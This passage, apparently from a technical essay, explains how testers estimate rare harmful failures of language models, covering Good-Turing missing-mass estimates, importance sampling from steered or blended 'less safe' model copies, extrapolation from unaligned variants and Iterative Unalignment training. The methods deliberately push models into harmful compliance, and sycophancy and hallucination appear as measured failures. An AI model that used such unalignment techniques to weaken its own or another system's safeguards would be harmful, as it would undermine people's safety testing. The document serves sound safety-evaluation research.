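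Ratios between modes are harder to estimate. If the counts are a and b, the logarithm of their ratio has a standard error of about √(1/a + 1/b). For ten invented sources and one reversed finding, the standard error is 1.05. The estimated ratio is 10, and its 95% interval extends by a factor of e^(1.96 × 1.05), or about 8, in each direction, from 1.3 to 78. This approximation is poor when a count is one. An exact interval for the share of invented sources among the 11 failures gives a ratio between 1.4 and about 430. This run therefore shows that invented sources are more common than reversed findings, but the size of the difference remains very uncertain. To estimate the ratio to within a factor of two in each direction, the tester would need about nine reversed findings, which would take about 90,000 answers.

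### Ten thousand answers to 313 requests

The largest direct-sampling counts mentioned so far come from Angell and colleagues, who drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Here are all five models:

| Model | Requests answered harmfully, most likely answer only | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
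| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking depends on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B below about 1,000 samples per request, and to more requests above that.

Despite such a reversal, the smaller test can still be right about which model fails more often. After n draws per request, the expected share of requests with at least one harmful answer is the average of 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ over the requests, where f is a request's failure rate. This share measures different things at different n. At n = 10,000, it is roughly the fraction of requests with a failure rate above 1 in 10,000. If one model fails one time in ten on 5% of requests and never on the others, and another fails one time in a thousand on every request, then after 10,000 draws per request the first will have failed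 on 5% of requests and the second on nearly all of them, but the first will have produced five times as many harmful answers.

Angell and colleagues check their importance-sampling estimates against counts from 10,000 draws, but they warn that even these counts are unreliable for requests with very low failure rates.

### The frequency of what didn't appear

The rule of three works for a mode or group of modes that the tester named before sampling, but not for the group of all modes that failed to appear, because that group depends on the sample. In the earlier example of 1,000 modes with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 each, about 905 are absent from 10,000 answers. Their combined frequency is about 90 in 10,000, far above the rule's upper bound of 3 in 10,000.

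Statisticians call this total the *missing mass*. I. J. Good published a formula for estimating it in 1953 and largely credited the formula to Alan Turing, who had devised it while working on the Enigma code. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, 2025), Good later forgot Turing's simple justification for the formula.

One simple justification is to set aside each of the n answers in turn and check whether its failure mode occurs among the others. The mode is new only if it occurs exactly once in the whole sample, so the fraction of answers with a new mode is the number of modes seen once (*singletons*) divided by n.

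The algebra agrees. A mode with frequency pᵢ is a singleton with probability n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all modes and dividing by n gives

E[singletons] / n = the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The right-hand side is the expected total frequency of the modes absent from n − 1 draws. *Forking* (2026) uses the same identity to estimate how often a text will continue in a way not seen before. The estimate applies to n − 1 draws rather than n, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a proof that this inflates it by at most 1/n on average. For the 1,000 rare modes, the expected number of singletons is about 90, which gives the right answer.

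Suppose a tester draws 10,000 answers and finds 60 failures in eight modes, with counts of 30, 15, 7, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three modes appeared only once, so the estimated total frequency of the modes that did not appear is 3 in 10,000. About three of the next 10,000 answers should therefore fail in a way that isn't yet on the list.

The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only three answers. The formulas of Chang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0 to 7.4 in 10,000 with a normal approximation, and 0.6 to 8.8 in 10,000 with a Poisson one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also quotes a guarantee that holds for any distribution, but with 10,000 draws it is plus or minus 5 in 100, or about 170 times the estimate, which is too wide to be useful here. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that the Good-Turing estimate closely followed the true value in simulations, but those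 results were averages over 100 trials, and a tester has only one. In the medical run, with counts of 10, 1 and 0, the estimate is 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the true frequency of the one missing mode.

The same method corrects the frequencies of rarely seen modes. The total frequency of all modes seen exactly once is about twice the number of modes seen twice, divided by n. Here that is 2 in 10,000, compared with 3 in 10,000 from the raw counts. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to deployed systems and counts any condition with fewer examples than a chosen minimum as part of the blind spot.

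The estimate depends on which failures the tester counts as singletons. If the tester counted each invented source as a separate mode because its title is different, nearly every failure would be a singleton and the estimate would approach the whole failure rate. If the clustering program discards one-off failures as noise, the estimate is zero. A single output wrongly flagged as a failure raises the estimate from 3 to 4 in 10,000 if it looks like a new mode. The formula also requires independent draws, so a tester who changes the prompt after each discovery can't use it.

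### How many modes are missing

The number of unseen modes is a separate problem, because a missing mass of 3 in 10,000 could be one mode or a million. Anne Chao found a lower bound in 1984. Write λ for a mode's expected count, which for a rare mode makes the probability of seeing it k times about λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. The expected numbers of modes seen zero times, once and twice are then

- F₀ = the sum of e^(−λ),
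- F₁ = the sum of λe^(−λ),
- F₂ = the sum of λ²e^(−λ)/2.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that F₁² can't be larger than F₀ × 2F₂, and therefore

F₀ ≥ F₁² / (2F₂).

In the worked case this is 3²/2 = 4.5 unseen modes, or 12.5 modes in all. The two sides are equal only if all the modes have the same frequency. Otherwise there are more unseen modes than the formula gives, possibly far more. For example, a thousand modes that each have a frequency of one in a billion would not show up in the counts.

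The inequality holds for expected counts, but the tester has only the observed ones. If one of the singletons had turned up a second time, the bound would have been 9 instead of 12.5. A common correction for small samples estimates the number of unseen modes as F₁(F₁ − 1)/(2(F₂ + 1)), which gives a total of 9.5 for the original counts. So there are probably a few more modes, and perhaps many.

Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes both quantities from a third, the number of new modes that further sampling will reveal. The classical Good-Toulmin estimator predicts this number for a new sample t times the size of the original by summing −(−t)ᵏ over the observed modes, where k is a mode's count. It works tolerably when t is at most 1, and predicts four new modes in the next 10,000 answers. For the next 20,000 (t = 2), it predicts about minus one billion, because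 the mode with 30 hits contributes −2³⁰. Smoothed versions reduce this instability, but Eriksson cites a proof that the largest t for which any method can predict reliably grows with the logarithm of the original sample size, unless one assumes something about the rare modes.

The usual assumption is a power law. Eriksson's version sets the exponent to the share of singletons among the observed modes, here 3/8, and predicts about 37 new modes by the time the tester has drawn a million answers. An exponent of 2/8 would give 17 new modes, and 4/8 would give 72. Eight modes are far too few to check whether a power law holds.

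Others have applied these estimators to ordinary model outputs, with similar difficulties. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked models 30,000 times for 20 mathematical theorems and used a smoothed Good-Turing estimator to predict how many more they could name. GPT-3.5 named 868 valid theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals reversed the order, at 1,064 for GPT-3.5 and 1,189 for GPT-4o. The reversal could be an artefact of the extrapolation, which goes to 100 times as many answers, well beyond Eriksson's horizon. Theorems within one list of 20 also aren't independent draws.

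McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, grouped ten answers to each question by meaning and estimated how many meanings the model could produce. Counting only the meanings that appeared made the models look more certain than they were, and correcting for unseen ones brought the estimates closer to those from 100 answers. For k observed groups among n answers, of which f₁ are singletons, the basic Good-Turing formula they start from is

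total = kn / (n − f₁).

It is undefined when every answer is a singleton, so they combine it with another estimator. It also gives too few failure modes when the missing modes are rarer than the others, as they usually are. The Good-Turing formula estimates the share of failures that the known modes account for, but McCabe and colleagues treat this as the share of modes that are known. For the 60 failures above, that share is 95%, and the resulting estimate is 8.4 modes, well short of Chao's 12.5.

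### Frequency without severity

None of these formulas accounts for harm. The estimated missing mass would be 3 in 10,000 whether the three singletons were two formatting errors and a misspelt name or three different ways of poisoning a patient. The interval around that estimate limits how often unseen modes are likely to occur, but a mode's expected harm is its frequency multiplied by the harm it does when it occurs, so a low frequency doesn't limit the expected harm unless the harm per occurrence is also limited.

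The unseen failures may also be more serious than the ones on the list. Developers train hardest against the worst failures, so those may well be among the rarest. Somebody has to see an example of a mode to judge how bad it is, and a tester sampling directly needs about 300,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing even one dangerous dose.

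## Weighting samples from a model that fails more often

A tester who can't make the 300,000 direct draws needed to see one dangerous dose can use importance sampling, which draws from a *proposal distribution* instead of the target and weights the samples to correct for the difference. The proposal is usually a copy of the model altered to fail more often. The method was first used for small probabilities in nuclear shielding calculations in 1950, according to *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995).

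### The weighted estimate

Let p(x) be the probability of an output under the target and q(x) its probability under the proposal. The *importance weight* is w(x) = p(x) / q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the mode frequency unchanged:

f(A) = the sum of p(x) over every output x in A = the sum of q(x) × w(x) over every output x in A.

The last expression is the average, over draws from the proposal, of a number that equals w(x) if the answer is in mode A and 0 if it isn't. The tester can therefore draw n answers from the proposal and estimate the frequency as

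f̂(A) = (1/n) × the sum of w(x) over the draws in A.

We can use the same samples to estimate how often each failure mode occurs. The estimate for a mode A is right on average as long as the proposal model can produce every output in A that the target model can produce.

The *self-normalised* form divides by the sum of all the weights instead of by n:

f̃(A) = (the sum of w(x) over the draws in A) / (the sum of w(x) over all draws).

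The average weight over many draws is 1, because q(x) × w(x) equals p(x), and the probabilities p(x) add up to 1. Both forms therefore approach the same value. Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, explains that the self-normalised form is useful when p(x) is known only up to a constant factor, since the factor cancels. But this form has a small bias, and the proposal must be able to produce everything the target can, including the good answers.

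For rare failures the ordinary form is usually better, because the self-normalised one also depends on the weights of the good answers, which contain no information about the mode. Hesterberg estimated the probability that a normally distributed number lies in its top 1%, using 40 draws from a proposal centred on the edge of that region. The ordinary form had about 1/36 of the mean squared error of direct sampling, while the self-normalised form had 1.7 times the error. Owen shows that with an ideal proposal the ordinary form can in principle reach zero variance, but the self-normalised form's relative standard error for a rare mode is still at least about 2/√n, or 6% with 1,000 draws.

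The choice doesn't affect relative frequencies, because the sum of the weights cancels when the tester divides one mode's estimate by the total.

### A thousand draws from a worse model

In the medical example, suppose the proposal invents a source in 1% of answers, reverses a finding in 20% and recommends a dangerous dose in 5%. For simplicity, suppose also that all the answers in a mode have the same weight. A typical run of 1,000 draws gives:

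| Mode | Count | Weight | Estimated frequency | Relative standard error | Direct draws needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, invented source | 10 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 31% | 10,000 |
| B, reversed finding | 200 | 0.0005 | 1 in 10,000 | 6% | 2.5 million |
| C, dangerous dose | 50 | 0.0002 | 1 in 100,000 | 14% | 5.3 million |

Reversed findings have the highest raw count and invented sources the lowest, but weighting the samples restores the true order of frequency. For mode A, the weighted rate is 10 × 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.001.

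The estimated total, 111 in 100,000, has a relative standard error of 28%, compared with 95% for 1,000 direct draws. Direct sampling would need about 11 times as many draws to match that precision, a far smaller gain than for modes B and C. Invented sources make up 90% of the total, and the proposal produced only ten of them.

In practice, the weights vary within a mode, which makes the estimate less precise. If their variance within mode A were 6.3 times their squared mean, the relative standard error for that mode would rise from 31% to 85%, hardly better than the 100% from 1,000 direct draws.

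Weighting can also magnify a judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge mistakes one good answer with a weight of 1 for a reversed finding. That adds 1/1,000 to the estimate for mode B, raising it from 1 to 11 in 10,000. The one mistake has ten times the weight of all 200 genuine reversed findings, which together weigh only 0.1. The same mistake under mode C would make dangerous doses look about 100 times as common as they are.

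Good answers normally have weights near 1. The average is 1.35, because they make up 74% of the proposal's output and 99.9% of the target's. If the judge wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000 as a reversed finding, the false flags add 1 in 1,000 to the estimate on average, as they would with direct sampling. In 48% of runs no false flag occurs and the estimate looks fine, but in the rest it is more than ten times too high.

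Confusing two modes does damage too. An invented source labelled as a reversed finding adds 0.1/1,000 to mode B and doubles its estimate.

These mistakes are easy to look for because the run contains only about 260 flagged answers. People can read all of them, or at least the ones with the largest weights. With direct sampling, they would have to collect over 200,000 answers to get that many failures.

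### Which probabilities the tester needs

The weight of an answer is a product of ratios, one for each token. Software adds logarithms instead, to avoid numbers too small to store:

log w(x) = the sum over all tokens of (log-probability under the target − log-probability under the proposal).

The tester needs the log-probability under both models of every token the proposal generated, including the one that ends the answer. The target doesn't have to generate anything, since one pass over the finished text gives its probabilities. The log-probabilities must reflect each model's temperature and any other decoding settings. If the target's settings exclude a token, any answer containing that token has a weight of zero. If the proposal's settings exclude a token that the target can generate, failures containing it never appear in the sample and the estimate is too low.

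When a model reasons before answering, each sample's weight must include the reasoning as well as the answer. Angell and colleagues show that this holds even if the judge reads only the final answer. For conversations, they propose having a simulated user write the user's turns and multiplying the weights of the model's turns. The simulated user's probabilities cancel because they are the same under both models.

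Outside testers can't always get log-probabilities from commercial models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, on Google's forum, the user J_Kvt reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't return them, although Gemini 2.5 Flash does. Importance weighting is therefore mainly useful to developers and to people testing models with public parameters.

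Even with full access, the probabilities can be slightly wrong. Developers often generate text with one program and recompute its probabilities with another, and *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) notes that the two can give different probabilities even when the model's parameters are identical. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the difference was small on average but reached 1.0 for some extreme tokens. Even small errors matter if they have the same sign, because an error of 0.001 in each token's log-probability would then change the weight of a 500-token answer by 65%. The program that generates the answers should therefore record the probabilities it used.

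The weights vary more as outputs get longer, even when every probability is exact. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that if the token ratios are independent, the average squared weight is a product with one factor per token. Each factor is 1 plus a measure of how much the two models differ at that token. If this measure is 0.01 at every token, the variance of the weights is 0.2 after 20 tokens, 6.3 after 200 and about 21,000 after 1,000.

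### Choosing the proposal

*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives the variance of the ordinary estimate for text from a language model. For a mode frequency it is

variance = (1/n) × (the sum of p(x)²/q(x) over every output x in A − f(A)²).

The proposal that minimises the variance of the estimate produces only outputs in A, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight then equals f(A), so the variance is zero. Nobody can use this proposal, because computing the weights requires the frequency the tester wants to know. The tester can instead aim for a model that fails in the same ways as the target, but more often.

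The proposal in the medical example falls well short of this. Invented sources make up 90% of the target's failures but only 4% of the proposal's. If the 260 failures had come in the target's proportions, with equal weights, the error of the total would have been 5% instead of 28%.

When there are several failure modes, no single proposal gives the best estimate of every rate. The ideal proposal for estimating the total failure rate would produce about nine dangerous doses in 1,000 draws, so the estimate for that mode would have an error of 33%. A tester who cares most about dangerous doses should accept a worse estimate of the total. Hesterberg gives a more extreme example, in which a proposal reduced the variance for a small probability by a factor of 37 but increased the variance for the overall mean by a factor of 1,433.

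Angell and colleagues shift the internal activations of a copy of the target while it runs, by an adjustable amount, to make unwanted answers more common. A stronger shift produces more failures but also moves the copy further from the target, so the weights become more uneven. Yang and colleagues point out that building and tuning this kind of proposal requires examples of failing outputs, which can be hard to find for a very rare failure. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, doesn't need such examples.

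*Mixing* brings the altered copy closer to the target. In Hesterberg's version, a share λ of the complete outputs comes from the target and the rest from the altered copy. The weight is then

w(x) = p(x) / (λ p(x) + (1 − λ) q(x)),

which can't exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, no weight exceeds 10, and the variance for a rare mode is at most about ten times that of direct sampling with the same number of draws. Hesterberg usually sets λ between 0.1 and 0.5. In the example with the normal distribution, a share of 10% hardly affected the ordinary estimate and reduced the error of the self-normalised one by a factor of 17.

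Angell and colleagues mix the two models at every token instead of mixing complete outputs. The proposal can still produce every output the target can, but the limit on the weights is much weaker. With a 10% share for the target, each token's ratio is at most 10, so the limit for a 200-token answer is 10²⁰⁰.

*Switching* means sampling the first few tokens from the altered copy and the rest from the target. The later tokens have a ratio of 1, so only the opening affects the weight. In the calculation above, switching after 20 tokens would reduce the variance of the weights for a 200-token answer from 6.3 to 0.2. This should work well for harmful requests, where the first words often determine whether the model refuses. It is less promising for dangerous doses, because the dose may come near the end of the answer.

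To choose the strength, the mixing share and the switching point, Angell and colleagues use the *cross-entropy method*. They draw a pilot sample from proposals with random settings, weight the failures in it, and pick the settings under which those weighted failures are most probable. In symbols, they maximise

the sum of w(x) × log q(x) over the failures in the pilot sample,

where w(x) uses the distribution that produced the pilot and q(x) is the candidate. This favours proposals close to the ideal one. They used 10% of the requests for the pilot and then one proposal for all the requests.

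The method can only tune for failures that appear in the pilot. In the medical example, 37% of pilots of 100 draws from the proposal would contain no invented source. After such a pilot, the tester would choose a proposal that suits reversed findings and dangerous doses, which together make up a tenth of the target's failures.

### Five hundred weighted samples against ten thousand direct ones

For all five models, Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers from the selected proposal for each of the 313 harmful requests described earlier. Using the same StrongREJECT judge, they compared the weighted estimates with the fractions from 10,000 direct draws. Most weighted estimates were close to those fractions, and they approached them faster than estimates from small direct samples did. Angell and colleagues conclude that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling,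 and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

They also checked the selection step and found that, for every model, the selected proposal had a lower mean squared error with 500 samples than proposals with other strengths.

Angell and colleagues also studied failures on innocent requests. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20 leading questions designed to bring out sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 designed to bring out hallucination, such as a question about the mating habits of the fictional Pacific tree octopus. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and an answer counted as a failure if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with sycophancy, the rarer failure. Ordinary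 questions would have been a harder test, but Angell and colleagues note that such questions produce these failures too rarely to check the estimates against direct counts.

The agreement on harmful requests is good evidence for probabilities around 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, but much weaker evidence for anything rarer. This is partly because, according to a footnote, Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful answer among the direct draws and raised every estimate below 1 in a million to 1 in a million.

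The exclusion matters most for the safest models. For Olmo-3-7B, the comparison would leave out more than 80% of the requests, the ones where a large overestimate would be easiest to see. If importance sampling gave an estimate of 1 in 1,000 for a request and 10,000 direct draws produced no harmful answer, the estimate would almost certainly be wrong, but the comparison would omit that request.

The direct estimates for the remaining requests are also biased. As with the dangerous dose, if a request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 stays in the comparison, its direct estimate is at least ten times too high, so a correct weighted estimate would look too low. Raising the smallest estimates to 1 in a million hides how much the two estimates disagree. If the weighted estimate were 5 in a trillion and the direct estimate were 1 in 10,000, they would appear to differ by a factor of 100 instead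 of 20 million.

For one harmful request, Angell and colleagues report an estimated probability of 5 in a trillion that Phi-4 gives a harmful answer. Sampling Phi-4 directly would take about 200 billion draws to produce one such answer on average. Ten thousand draws without one would only show that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 60 million times the estimate. The estimate shows that the harmful answers the altered copy happened to write are extremely unlikely under Phi-4, but Phi-4 may be more likely to write other harmful answers. If the estimate rests on 500 draws, one more harmful answer with a weight of 0.0001 would have made it 40,000 times larger.

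In an appendix, Angell and colleagues report that 500 weighted samples gave a non-zero estimate for more requests than 1,000 direct samples did. This shows that sampling from the proposal finds failures, but it is little evidence that the estimates are accurate, because a non-zero estimate can be as low as a few in a trillion.

The comparison also can't reveal the judge's errors, because the same judge labelled both sets of answers. With 500 draws, one false flag with a weight near 1 adds 2 in 1,000 to the estimated rate, 20 times a rate of 1 in 10,000.

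### Extrapolating from less safe models

Another approach measures the failure rate in several models between a less safe variant and the target, then extends the trend to the target. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) blended the token scores of Qwen 3 4B and a version less inclined to refuse. They varied the proportions and measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request. Once the compliance rate fell below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as the blend moved toward the target. If one blend complies 10% of the time and the next, one step closer to the target, complies 1% of the time, the predicted rate is 0.1% after another step and 0.01% after two.

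The reduction in the title comes from a test of how well the method ranks requests, not how accurate those rates are. Pernice and Aranguri took requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts, that the original model never complied with in 100 attempts. They divided these into requests with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 attempts and requests with none, then used the AUROC to measure how well each method told the groups apart. The AUROC is the probability that a random request from the first group gets a higher score than a random request from the second. The extrapolation reached the same AUROC as direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers. But multiplying all its estimates by 1,000 would leave the AUROC unchanged, so the result supports using the method to rank requests but doesn't establish that it measures frequencies.

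It also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampling in this comparison drew directly from the less safe variant, without the mixing, switching and selection that Angell and colleagues use. The self-normalised form again did worse than the ordinary one. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical observation and may not hold elsewhere.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) tests a similar extrapolation against actual rates. The method needs two versions of a model, from before and after a round of safety training. The difference between their token probabilities defines a scale, α. The safer version is at −1, the earlier one is at 0, and higher values give models that fail more often.

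1. *Amplify.* They move up the scale until failures are common.
2. *Locate.* They find a good place to measure without labelling any answers. At each value of α they estimate how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of the earlier version, and use this as a rough guide to the shape of the failure curve. They pick the highest point at which the logarithm of the failure rate still seems to change at a steady pace.
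3. *Estimate.* They label one batch of 1,024 answers at that point, and use it to estimate both the failure rate there and the slope of the line.

Getting a slope from a single batch takes a small derivation. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs. For each output, let s(x) be the rate at which the logarithm of its probability changes with α. The derivative of its probability is then its probability times s(x), so dividing the derivative of P(α) by P(α) gives

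slope of log P(α) = the average of s(x) over the failing outputs.

The tester can compute s(x) for each sampled failure from the two models' token probabilities. If α* is the measuring point, the estimate for another point β is

P̂(β) = P̂(α*) × e^((β − α*) × slope).

In the paper's main example, a model has to compare two secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. At α* = 4.5, 124 of the 1,024 answers failed. The safer version is 5.5 units away, so an error of 0.1 in the slope would change its estimated failure rate by a factor of 1.7.

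Reichherzer and colleagues compared the method with direct counts for 41 combinations of task and model, all based on Qwen3-8B. In 29 of them the model had to write a short piece of code, and in 12 a complete function. They also applied importance weighting to the same batches, and separately to batches chosen by the cross-entropy method. An error of 1.36 in this table means that the estimate was too high or too low by that factor:

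| Method | Median error, short code | Median error, functions | Labelled answers | All sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | 1.36 | 1.39 | 21,500 | 69,200 |
| Weighting, same batches | 1.35 | 1.30 | 21,500 | 69,200 |
| Weighting, cross-entropy selection | 1.19 | 1.42 | 76,800 | 76,800 |

The extrapolated rate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of the 41 cases, which is stronger evidence than a ranking. Some of the direct counts used over 100,000 answers, but each included at least five failures, so the test covers only rates down to a few in 100,000. The method saves more labeling than sampling, because the search for the measuring point also requires many answers.

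The measuring point has to suit the estimator. When Reichherzer and colleagues extrapolated from the points the cross-entropy method had chosen for importance weighting, the median error on short code was a factor of 134. Only 6 of 35 extrapolations from one unit above those points were within a factor of three. With importance weighting, all 35 estimates were still within a factor of three at two units above. At three units, the median error was only a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low because the answer that had supplied 99.1% of it at two units didn't appear in the new batch.

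Importance weighting had its largest errors on complete functions, which can fail in more than one way. For one function with a direct rate of 1.2 in 10,000, both weighted estimates were more than 60 times too low, while the extrapolation was only 31% too high. The extrapolation did worse in other cases. In one, it was five times too high, while both weighted estimates were within 55%.

Extrapolating along a straight line can also fail because different modes become common at different speeds. Suppose a scale leads from the target in the medical example to the proposal, and the logarithm of each mode's frequency follows a straight line along it. Near the proposal, reversed findings dominate, so the logarithm of the total failure rate also looks straight, and its slope changes by only 5% over the last fifth of the scale. Extrapolating the total from the proposal to the target gives a failure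 rate of 1.3 in 10,000, but the true rate is 11 in 10,000. The estimate is too low because it reflects mostly reversed findings and leaves out nearly all the invented sources. Extrapolating each mode separately would give the right answer, but only for modes that the tester has distinguished.

An accurate total can hide this problem, as it did for one function in the study. The function had to read a file, and safety training had taught the model to use a safe loading command instead of an unsafe one. For one trained version, the extrapolated failure rate was within 14% of the rate found by direct counting. But all five failures in the direct count used the safe command and merely failed to catch an error message. Amplification reverses the training, so it presumably brings back mostly the unsafe command. If so, the estimate was based mostly on unsafe loading and matched the frequency of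 uncaught errors by luck.

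## How a whole mode can be missed, and which checks reveal it

A proposal can fail often but almost never in the way the target usually does. This probably happened with the file-reading function, where the total came out right by luck. In such cases, importance weighting is more likely to give a total that is far too low but looks very precise.

### The coverage condition

As mentioned earlier, the weighted estimate for a mode A is right on average only if the proposal leaves out no part of the mode:

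q(x) > 0 for every output x in A with p(x) > 0.

If the proposal can't produce some of the outputs in A, the estimate converges to the frequency of only the outputs in A that it can produce, no matter how many samples are drawn.

Language models meet this condition by default, because the function that turns their scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero. Truncated decoding violates it by setting the probabilities of some tokens to zero and scaling up the rest so that they add up to 1. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) describes the common rules for choosing which tokens to drop. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Two other rules drop every token whose probability is below a threshold. The threshold is fixed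 in ε-sampling and is a fraction of the highest token probability in min-p.

Using the same truncation rule for both models doesn't restore coverage, because each model keeps a different set of tokens. Suppose both use top-p with p = 0.9, and three tokens could come next. The target gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and keeps all three because the first two add up to only 0.8. The altered copy gives them 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and drops the third because the first two add up to 0.95. If the third token begins an invented title, the target writes that title a fifth of the time and the copy never does. Turning truncation off in the proposal is safer, whatever the target uses. This may waste some draws on answers with zero weight, but it causes no bias.

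### A mode the proposal almost never produces

A positive probability can still be far too small. Suppose the proposal in the medical example reverses findings and recommends dangerous doses as often as before, but invents a source in only one answer in a million:

| Mode | Frequency under the target | Frequency under the proposal | Weight | Expected count in 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, invented source | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
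| B, reversed finding | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 0.0005 | 200 |
| C, dangerous dose | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 0.0002 | 50 |

This could easily happen if the tester built the proposal from examples of answers that misreport real studies.

In 99.9% of runs of 1,000 draws, no invented source appears. The tester finds about 200 reversed findings and 50 dangerous doses, and estimates a total failure rate of 1.1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. Reversed findings also seem to make up 91% of failures, when they actually make up 9%.

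In the remaining 0.1% of runs, an invented source turns up with a weight of 1,000. It adds 1,000/1,000 = 1 to the estimate, which now implies that practically every answer fails. (The self-normalised form would give about one half.) The average over all possible runs is still exactly right:

0.999 × 0.00011 + 0.001 × 1.00011 ≈ 0.00111.

The estimator is therefore unbiased, but nearly every estimate it gives is wrong. Repeating the run usually doesn't expose the problem, because in nine out of ten sets of 100 runs, no run contains an invented source and all 100 estimates agree closely.

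Direct sampling would have done much better. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) prove in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that if a proposal produces an event far less often than the target does, direct sampling works at some sample sizes where importance sampling doesn't. Their proof uses n = 1/√(p(A) q(A)), which is about 32,000 for invented sources. That many direct draws would contain about 32 invented sources, while the same number from the proposal would contain one in only 3% of runs.

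### Scarcity and dispersion

Yang and colleagues split the variance of the weighted estimate into two parts. Let f be the true failure rate and r the share of the proposal's answers that fail. Then

variance = (f² / n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first term, event scarcity, is large when the proposal rarely fails. The second, weight dispersion, is large when the proposal's failures come in different proportions from the target's. The chi-square divergence χ² measures that mismatch:

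χ² = the sum, over failing outputs, of (share of the target's failures)² / (share of the proposal's failures), minus 1.

If all the outputs in a mode have the same weight, the sum can run over modes instead of individual outputs. Invented sources are 90.1% of the target's failures and 4 in a million of the proposal's, so they contribute 0.901² / 0.000004, or about 203,000. The other two modes contribute almost nothing.

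| Source of the 1,000 draws | Event scarcity | Weight dispersion | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (direct sampling) | 900 | 0 | 95% |
| Earlier proposal, A in 1% of answers | 2.8 | 77 | 28% |
| New proposal, A in one answer in a million | 3.0 | 812,000 | 2,850% |
| New proposal, as estimated from a typical run | 3.0 | 0.3 | 6% |

The new proposal fails 225 times as often as the target, and its estimates have 900 times the variance of direct sampling. The last row shows what the tester sees when the sample contains no invented source. The calculated 95% interval runs from about 1.0 to 1.2 in 10,000, far below the true rate of 11.1 in 10,000.

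### Iterative Unalignment

The new proposal multiplies the frequency of reversed findings by 2,000 and that of dangerous doses by 5,000, but divides the frequency of invented sources by 1,000. Yang and colleagues designed Iterative Unalignment to keep these factors similar while training a copy of the model to fail.

The training needs a *surrogate*, a score that rises as the failure becomes more likely and that the tester can compute for answers that don't fail. If the failure is the appearance of a certain word, the surrogate can be the average log-probability of that word over all positions in the answer. Each training step draws 128 answers from the current copy and changes the copy's parameters to increase

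the average of (surrogate − λ × penalty).

The penalty measures how far the copy has moved from the original model. At each position in an answer, the program compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It then adds up the results across positions. The program also adjusts the penalty's strength, λ, during training, raising it to keep the copy closer to the original if the weights in a batch become too uneven. After 300 steps the tester freezes the copy, draws a fresh sample and weights it as usual.

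Yang and colleagues use a toy example to show why penalising χ² directly works badly, even though χ² appears in the variance. Their toy proposal draws mostly from one side of the failing region and rarely from the other. Most batches contain nothing from the rarely sampled side, so the χ² calculated from them is far too low. In the medical example, a typical run gives a χ² of 0.07 instead of 203,000. The KL divergence from the proposal to the target depends mainly on outputs that the proposal produces often, and in the toy example most batches gave nearly the right value for it.

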